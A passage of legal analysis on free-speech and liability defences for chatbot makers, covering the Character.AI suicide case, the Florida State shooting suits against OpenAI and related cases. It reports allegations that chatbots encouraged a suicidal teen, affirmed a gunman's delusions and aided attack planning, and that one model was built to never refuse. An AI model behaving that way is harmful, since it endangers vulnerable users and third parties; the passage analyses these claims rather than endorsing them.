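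Three youth organisations, Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance, supported Garcia in an amicus brief that a University of Colorado law clinic wrote. *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, by Grigic, one of the student lawyers, summarises the brief. The groups argued that a large language model, the kind of program that generates a chatbot's replies, produces text by statistical methods and without human intent, and they pointed out that copyright law already denies protection to work that no human created. They also argued that the judge could not settle the free-speech question without evidence about how the system works. That was a more modest request than asking for a ruling that the output is not speech, and it is close to what Conway did.

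### Whether the output is speech

Conway first held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. People in court can normally assert only their own rights, but judges make exceptions for sellers whose customers would lose access to something. Conway compared the company to a beer vendor that the US Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a ban on sales to young men. She cited *Zamora* and *Davidson* because the judges in both had recognised the public's right of access to programmes or ideas.

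The company still had to show that its chatbot's output was speech, and Conway found that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". It had compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in video games, and users' conversations with them to exchanges on social media. Conway answered that the company had to show how the chatbot's output resembles these media in the respects that earned them protection. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot, music and the player's interaction with a virtual world.

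Her demand was reasonable, but the company had a plausible answer. Like a video game, its app offers characters, dialogue and interaction, and the character in Setzer's last conversation came from a television series. It is harder to say whether anyone is communicating ideas through these features. The writers of a video game usually choose what its characters say, but nobody at Character Technologies wrote or approved the replies that Setzer received.

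On this question, Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies select posts. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm written to remove posts supporting a particular position carries out a human choice about what to publish. She asked whether a human being still makes an expressive choice when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second example, and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that it is speech at this stage.

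Barrett's opinion only weakly supports that conclusion. She wrote only for herself, discussed removing posts rather than generating text, and raised the question without answering it. Her question also concerns the rights of the speaker, whereas the company was asserting the rights of its audience.

Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, though some accounts suggest she ruled that it is not. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing Garcia, says Conway concluded that the outputs lack the necessary human intent. But she agreed with the company that the test of intent Garcia proposed belongs to cases about expressive conduct, such as flag-burning. Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, reported more accurately for the Associated Press that the company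 had lost the argument "at least for now".

Because Conway stopped there, she did not apply the incitement test that had defeated Byers and the McCollum family. She also did not decide whether the First Amendment would protect the chatbot's messages if they were speech.

### Duty of care and the product ruling

Character Technologies also used the defence that had succeeded in *Watters* and *James*, arguing that it owed Setzer no duty of care because it had no special relationship with him. Conway agreed that the company had not taken on the kind of duty that a hospital owes to a patient in its custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm that they are in a position to control. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew the dangers before they released the app, and Conway held that these allegations were enough.

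The ruling may not help plaintiffs in other states, since each state has its own law on duty of care. Garcia would also have had to prove at trial what the company knew.

On product liability, Conway accepted the main lesson of the copycat cases, that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products, and cited *Wilson*, *Watters* and *James* for it. But judges had disagreed about apps and social media platforms. A California judge had said Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state had allowed product claims over how several platforms worked. A Florida trial judge had ruled that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a suit claiming that its design had distracted a driver who then hit someone. That claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea the app expressed.

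Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. Some allegations were about content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. Others were about design, such as the complaints that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

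An age check fits this distinction well, because a company can add one without changing what its chatbots say to adults. The human mannerisms fit it poorly, because a habit like typing "Uhm" is a design feature made of words. Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in a student law review, contrasts a chatbot with a lawnmower that lacks a blade guard, which is defective whatever it communicates. If a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate language, banning that design nearly amounts to banning the language.

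Another federal judge had already rejected a similar distinction in a suit against a video game company. FIRE quotes the judge's comparison with a rule that forbids authors to end chapters on cliffhangers. Such a rule would plainly restrict what authors write, even though it would only change where a chapter heading goes.

Conway let most of the lawsuit proceed. She allowed the claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, and a claim that the sexual conversations broke a Florida law protecting children online. She also let Garcia proceed against Google, both as the alleged maker of a component and for allegedly helping Character Technologies distribute a product it knew to be defective. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact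 for such a claim and the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer, not his mother. The founders remained in the case while Garcia's lawyers gathered evidence on whether a Florida court had authority over them.

### Objections to the ruling

FIRE argued that arranging words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever tool produces them. Developers choose the training material and adjust the model until it responds as they want, and users then steer it with their messages. FIRE also pointed to people who had sued AI companies for defamation over false statements by chatbots. It reasoned that chatbot output could not defame anyone if it were not speech.

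The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital-rights groups, made a similar argument about developers and users, but added that the right to receive information does not depend on the rights of its source. They cited a 1965 Supreme Court ruling that protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, whether or not the governments that sent it had any rights. This is the strongest objection to Conway's reasoning because it removes the need to find a human speaker. Dobson Santiago agrees, and would ask only whether the words had meaning for the reader.

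The argument about developers' choices is less damaging to Conway because, as FIRE acknowledged in a footnote, the company had raised only its users' rights and had not asked her to rule on the developers' own. The argument is also risky for the company, because the more a chatbot's replies express its makers' choices, the harder it is for them to disown those replies. Garcia had the opposite problem. Her lawyers called the outputs mere computation, but FIRE pointed out that their complaint blamed the defendants' "words, what they said to Sewell".

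Both briefs warned about what governments could do if chatbot output were unprotected. FIRE asked whether officials could then ban AI systems from criticising them. Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that generative AI is "unhooked to human intervention" once its makers have set rough limits, so its output does not communicate anyone's thoughts. His argument answers the claim about developers, but it gives no reason why readers should lose access to political criticism just because a machine composed it.

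In the same article, the law professor Eugene Volokh defended the older rule against liability. He argued that authors should not have to fear damages because a tiny fraction of their audience acts harmfully. Most great literature is emotionally manipulative, he said, and a jury should not decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide too favourably. The comparison with a play is weaker for a chatbot that wrote its replies for one boy after he had told it about his suicidal thoughts.

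Classifying the output as speech would not necessarily have ended the case. Mary Anne Franks, another law professor, pointed out that some speech is unprotected and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. The two digital-rights groups took no position on whether Garcia should win, and said that protecting chatbot output would not rule out liability. FIRE compared Setzer's conversations to speaking with an impersonator dressed as a *Game of Thrones* character. Such a performer would be speaking, but a court could still consider what the performer said to a suicidal child and why.

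### The appeal request and the settlement

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately, and both amicus briefs, filed on June 23, 2025, supported the request. FIRE warned that early rulings on new technology can shape the law for decades. Its example was a 1997 decision on the liability of online services that hundreds of courts later followed, though that decision, unlike Conway's, came from a federal appeals court.

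The request did not lead to an appeal ruling. In September 2025 the two sides were still arguing before Conway about whether Shazeer belonged in the case. On January 7, 2026, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reported, citing federal court filings, that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle several lawsuits over harm to young users, including the suicides of two teenagers. In late February Law360 still described the settlement in Garcia's case as pending, while an Orlando law firm claimed a share of the fees.

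Conway's order therefore remains the decision of one trial judge and does not bind any other judge, even in her own district. If the company had appealed and the Eleventh Circuit had ruled on the free-speech question, that ruling would have bound every federal trial judge in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Like *Byers*, the order is only persuasive authority, and it gives other judges little to adopt on free speech because Conway left the main question open. Her rulings on duty and design defects are more definite, though they interpret Florida law.

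Other suits against Character Technologies might have tested Judge Conway's approach. Garcia's law firms had filed one in Texas in December 2024 over two other minors, and the families of girls aged 12 to 14 filed three more in September 2025. Dobson Santiago counts five later suits that settled in January 2026 and reports no ruling in any of them that followed or rejected Conway's order.

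## Does the film-makers' defence work when a chatbot user attacks other people?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects the maker of a chatbot when a user attacks other people. Suits over such attacks are closer to *Byers* than Megan Garcia's was, because the victims played no part in the speech. Byers was at work when a viewer of *Natural Born Killers* shot her, and the people shot at Florida State University in April 2025 had nothing to do with the alleged gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. The film-makers' defence fits these suits well if the chatbot only gave general information or discussed violence, but badly if the user's messages revealed a plan to hurt people and the chatbot helped with it.

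### The Florida State University suits

The shooting killed two people. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, with murder and attempted murder, and intend to seek the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued Ikner and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, 2026.

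The lawyer Rinkerman (2026) summarises Joshi's complaint in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions, agreed that he was sane and rational, helped convince him that change can require violence, and gave him information that he used in planning. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to avoid such discussions and to alert a person when the police might need to investigate. Her claims against OpenAI include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which normally means handing an object to someone unfit to use it, such as a child. Joshi applies negligent entrustment to Ikner's account, which OpenAI could have suspended or restricted.

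Joshi also anticipates a defence under Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. She argues that the law does not cover ChatGPT's replies because OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating them.

In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi answered in October that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Public accounts of the two filings do not show whether either cites *Byers* or *Rice*, the suit over the manual for contract killers. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling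 on the motion.

At least three more people have sued over the same shooting. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the survivor Reese Gourley filed a federal suit in August. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) and the *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), both dated July 14, also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The docket numbers of the Joshi, Mall and Askins suits carry the initials of three different judges, so judges in the same courthouse could reach conflicting answers.

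### Other suits over ChatGPT and deaths

The facts are worse for OpenAI in the suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, injured dozens and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police but decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Victims and relatives accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack.

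OpenAI's motion to dismiss those suits became public on December 7. Psychotherapists have a special duty to warn when a patient threatens a specific person, and the company denied having the same duty. It also accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and said ChatGPT had refused requests more than 1,800 times and suggested seeking professional help more than 500 times.

Another case with a third-party victim arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. A California state suit is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's killing, while Soelberg's estate has sued in federal court over his suicide. On April 13, 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found substantial doubt that the state case would resolve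 every issue, which is a procedural question unrelated to free speech.

Many of the other suits concern users who harmed themselves. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 California cases in January (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October. None of these cases is known to have produced a 2026 ruling on a free-speech defence.

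### A film and a conversation

Every viewer of *Natural Born Killers* saw the same film, so damages for Byers would have affected what the whole public could watch. ChatGPT writes each reply for one user, and nobody else loses anything if it refuses to help that user. Joshi can therefore argue that the rulings for film-makers and broadcasters rest on a concern for the wider audience that hardly applies to her case.

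The best answer comes from Tone (2026), in the FIRE article *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* Tone compares a chatbot to a book, but also to a stranger giving advice, since courts protect private conversation too. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man taunted a business visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the taunter owed the visitor nothing, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can reject what he hears. That reasoning does not easily apply to Chabba or Byers, who never had a chance to reject the words. But neither did the girl in *Olivia N.*, and she lost, so a plaintiff needs another difference between a chatbot and a film.

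The most promising difference is that a chatbot can respond to danger. Stone could not see who was watching his film or stop the videotape when a viewer started to plan a robbery. ChatGPT receives the user's messages, and OpenAI's defence relies on its ability to act on them. In the suit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, the company stressed that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). These responses are evidence of care, but also that the system repeatedly detected danger, which makes it harder for OpenAI to call the harm unforeseeable.

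Tone objects that a newspaper can check every sentence before printing it, while an AI company cannot check every reply. Fear of damages would push developers to block whole subjects for everyone. This is a serious objection to liability for any harmful reply, but a weaker one to a duty to act on alarms that the company's own systems have already raised. The Tumbler Ridge case shows the promise and limits of such a duty. OpenAI found and banned Van Rootselaar's account, but Van Rootselaar was evidently still using ChatGPT that autumn, since the two sides now dispute how an autumn update affected the replies.

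### Intent when nobody wrote the words

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and said, "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Mall and Askins both quote him at the start of their complaints. But ChatGPT is not a person, which weakens their position. The people who built it did not write the replies, and OpenAI denies that it could have known of the plan.

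None of Joshi's claims against OpenAI requires proof that the company wanted anyone hurt, but the First Amendment could make intent relevant. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that the amendment probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing, subject to the existing exceptions. If a court agrees, Joshi must show that an exception applies, and the incitement exception requires intent. *Rice* offers another route, but the publisher in that case stipulated that it had a criminal purpose, and OpenAI has good reason not to do the same.

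The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs face the problem more directly because they allege aiding and abetting. Tone points to a case in which families of terrorism victims sued Twitter over terrorists' use of its site. The US Supreme Court rejected the families' claims because the claims rested "less on affirmative misconduct and more on passive nonfeasance". Tone argues that a company that merely did too little to prevent harm has not aided it. The plaintiffs can answer that Twitter carried messages written by its users, whereas ChatGPT composed its own replies. That answer shows that OpenAI's system actively contributed, but not that anyone at OpenAI wanted to help a killer.

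Plaintiffs may instead argue that a chatbot's design shows intent. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly harassed her while using ChatGPT claims that OpenAI designed an earlier model, GPT-4o, "to never say no", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). Proof of this would suggest that OpenAI wanted an agreeable chatbot and accepted some risk, which would support a claim of carelessness much better than a claim that the company intended violence.

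### General information and a known plan

Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) makes the case for treating the alleged Florida conversations like a reference book. The magazine argues that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in reply to questions that were not obviously asked with murderous intent. If so, OpenAI's position is close to that of the mushroom guide's publisher, and arguably better, because the guide contained errors.

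Joshi's best argument is that the questions should be read together. Unlike a library book, a chatbot can have access to a user's earlier messages when it replies. An ordinary question about a place may mean something different after a user has described an intention to hurt people there. How much Ikner disclosed, and how much of it was available to ChatGPT when it answered, may therefore matter more than whether each answer was harmless in itself.

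Even Tone, writing for FIRE, accepts part of this argument. He distinguishes a stranger who explains in general how a crime works from one who hears of a plan to rob a particular bank and coaches the robber through it. He calls the coaching "informed collaboration" and notes that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to unlawful conduct. But he doubts that developers, given the number of conversations, could foresee what an individual user will do. A plaintiff would have to show that someone at the company knew of the plan, or persuade a court that information the company's system received counts as knowledge.

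### The questions from 2002 applied to four cases

The table applies the questions that the Louisiana judges asked about the film in 2002 to the film itself, the manual in *Rice*, Sewell Setzer's last exchange with Character.AI, and the Florida conversations as Joshi alleges them. For Setzer, the act is suicide, as in *McCollum*. The judges answered the questions only for the film. The other answers are the author's own, and no court has adopted them.

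| | Does it urge the act? | Does it command a concrete act now? | Does it promote the act in concrete terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural Born Killers* | No | No | No |
| The manual in *Rice* | Arguably, since it addresses would-be killers | No, it leaves the victim and the time to the reader | Yes |
| Setzer's last exchange | Not expressly | Yes, but the act is to "come home" | No |
| The alleged Florida conversations | Possibly, if the alleged encouragement was explicit | Joshi's main allegations include no command | Possibly, if the replies helped with an apparent plan |

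Setzer's exchange has the immediacy that the film and the manual lacked. The chatbot asked one boy to do something, and he died moments later. But a reader can recognise "come home" as a request to die only by knowing what Setzer meant by it. Reading the earlier conversations as well as the last lines would be the equivalent of watching the whole film. OpenAI would find it hard to object to that method, since it asked for a "full reading" of Raine's chat history in its own defence.

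The Florida allegations are weaker on immediacy. According to Rinkerman's summary, Joshi alleges that ChatGPT gave Ikner what he "viewed as encouragement". The Louisiana judges accepted that Edmondson may have been inspired by the film and still ruled against Byers, so a user's impression is not enough. The alleged statement that change can require violence is also close to the abstract teaching that *Brandenburg* protects. Joshi's case is stronger on practical help, but only if the conversations show more than a series of ordinary questions.

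A test based on the words rather than the speaker's intent could help either side. If the chatbot's replies were innocuous, it would help OpenAI by making embarrassing internal memos about safety irrelevant. Plaintiffs would benefit if the replies plainly urged an attack, because they would not need to find a person who had intended it. The benefit to OpenAI is more certain, because the Louisiana judges called intent "not material" in a case where the film itself was not incitement. They did not hold that words alone could make a defendant liable, so a court faced with words that did urge violence could still require proof of intent.

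### Whether the company must guard against a user's crimes

OpenAI could win without any ruling on free speech if it owed no duty of care to the people its users attacked. It rejects the comparison with psychotherapists by relying on the special-relationship rule that Byers also had to overcome. A therapist treats a limited number of patients and is trained to judge their threats, whereas a chatbot company has a vast number of users. A duty to report would make the company pass on the private messages of many people who were only angry, joking or writing fiction.

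Joshi has stronger legal support than Byers had. Judge Conway accepted that a chatbot company can owe a duty in Florida because its own activity creates a foreseeable risk, and Joshi also sued there. *Weirum* rested on a similar idea. Whether ChatGPT created the danger at the university or only failed to stop it depends on the disputed conversations. OpenAI can also stress that Setzer used the chatbot himself, while Chabba died because another person decided to shoot.

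Free speech can affect this question even if it does not bar the suit. Tone notes that California courts weigh the consequences to the community before they recognise a duty, and that in *McCollum* Croskey counted the First Amendment among those consequences. A judge could therefore reject Joshi's claim partly to protect the flow of information, without deciding whether ChatGPT's replies are speech.

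The case for a duty is strongest when the company knows who is in danger. In *Doe*, OpenAI said it suspended the former boyfriend's account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation, and the woman sued a day later. Judge Harold Kahn then ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This temporary order shows that a court can protect one person from one user without restricting what ChatGPT tells everyone else, though it did not make OpenAI liable for anything.

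### Claims about design, warnings and marketing

Plaintiffs try to avoid the copycat cases by suing over something other than the chatbot's words. Garcia's lawyers framed her case around faulty design choices for this reason, according to AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*. Judges do not always accept the distinction. One family sued Netflix over a girl's suicide after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a series that depicts a suicide. They blamed the algorithm that recommended it to vulnerable children, but the court answered, in a passage Tone quotes, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

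Joshi's complaint about the missing alert is harder to dismiss in that way. An alert would respond to what the user wrote, and OpenAI could add one without changing ChatGPT's replies. But the less her claim depends on the replies, the more it looks like a claim that OpenAI failed to report a stranger's crime, which raises the problem of duty again. Her demand that ChatGPT avoid certain discussions has the opposite difficulty, because it directly concerns what the chatbot may say.

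A failure-to-warn claim fits Garcia better than Joshi. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the dangers, and Conway accepted this as a sufficient link between the missing warning and his death. The shooting of Chabba did not depend on whether Chabba used ChatGPT, so Joshi would have to identify somebody who would have acted differently after a warning and explain how that would have prevented the attack.

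Claims of deceptive marketing concern what the company said about its product. On June 1, 2026, Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman on Florida's behalf. He alleged that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Four of the ten counts rest on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), Calvert expects the suit to serve as a "plaintiff's playbook".

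On the marketing counts, Florida must show that OpenAI's own statements about safety were misleading, but it need not show that any reply was incitement. The First Amendment gives misleading advertising little protection. OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court in July, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*). A victory for the state could change how OpenAI describes or runs ChatGPT, but it would not by itself compensate Joshi. To win damages on the same theory, she would have to connect a misleading statement about safety to the shooting of a man who may never have read it.
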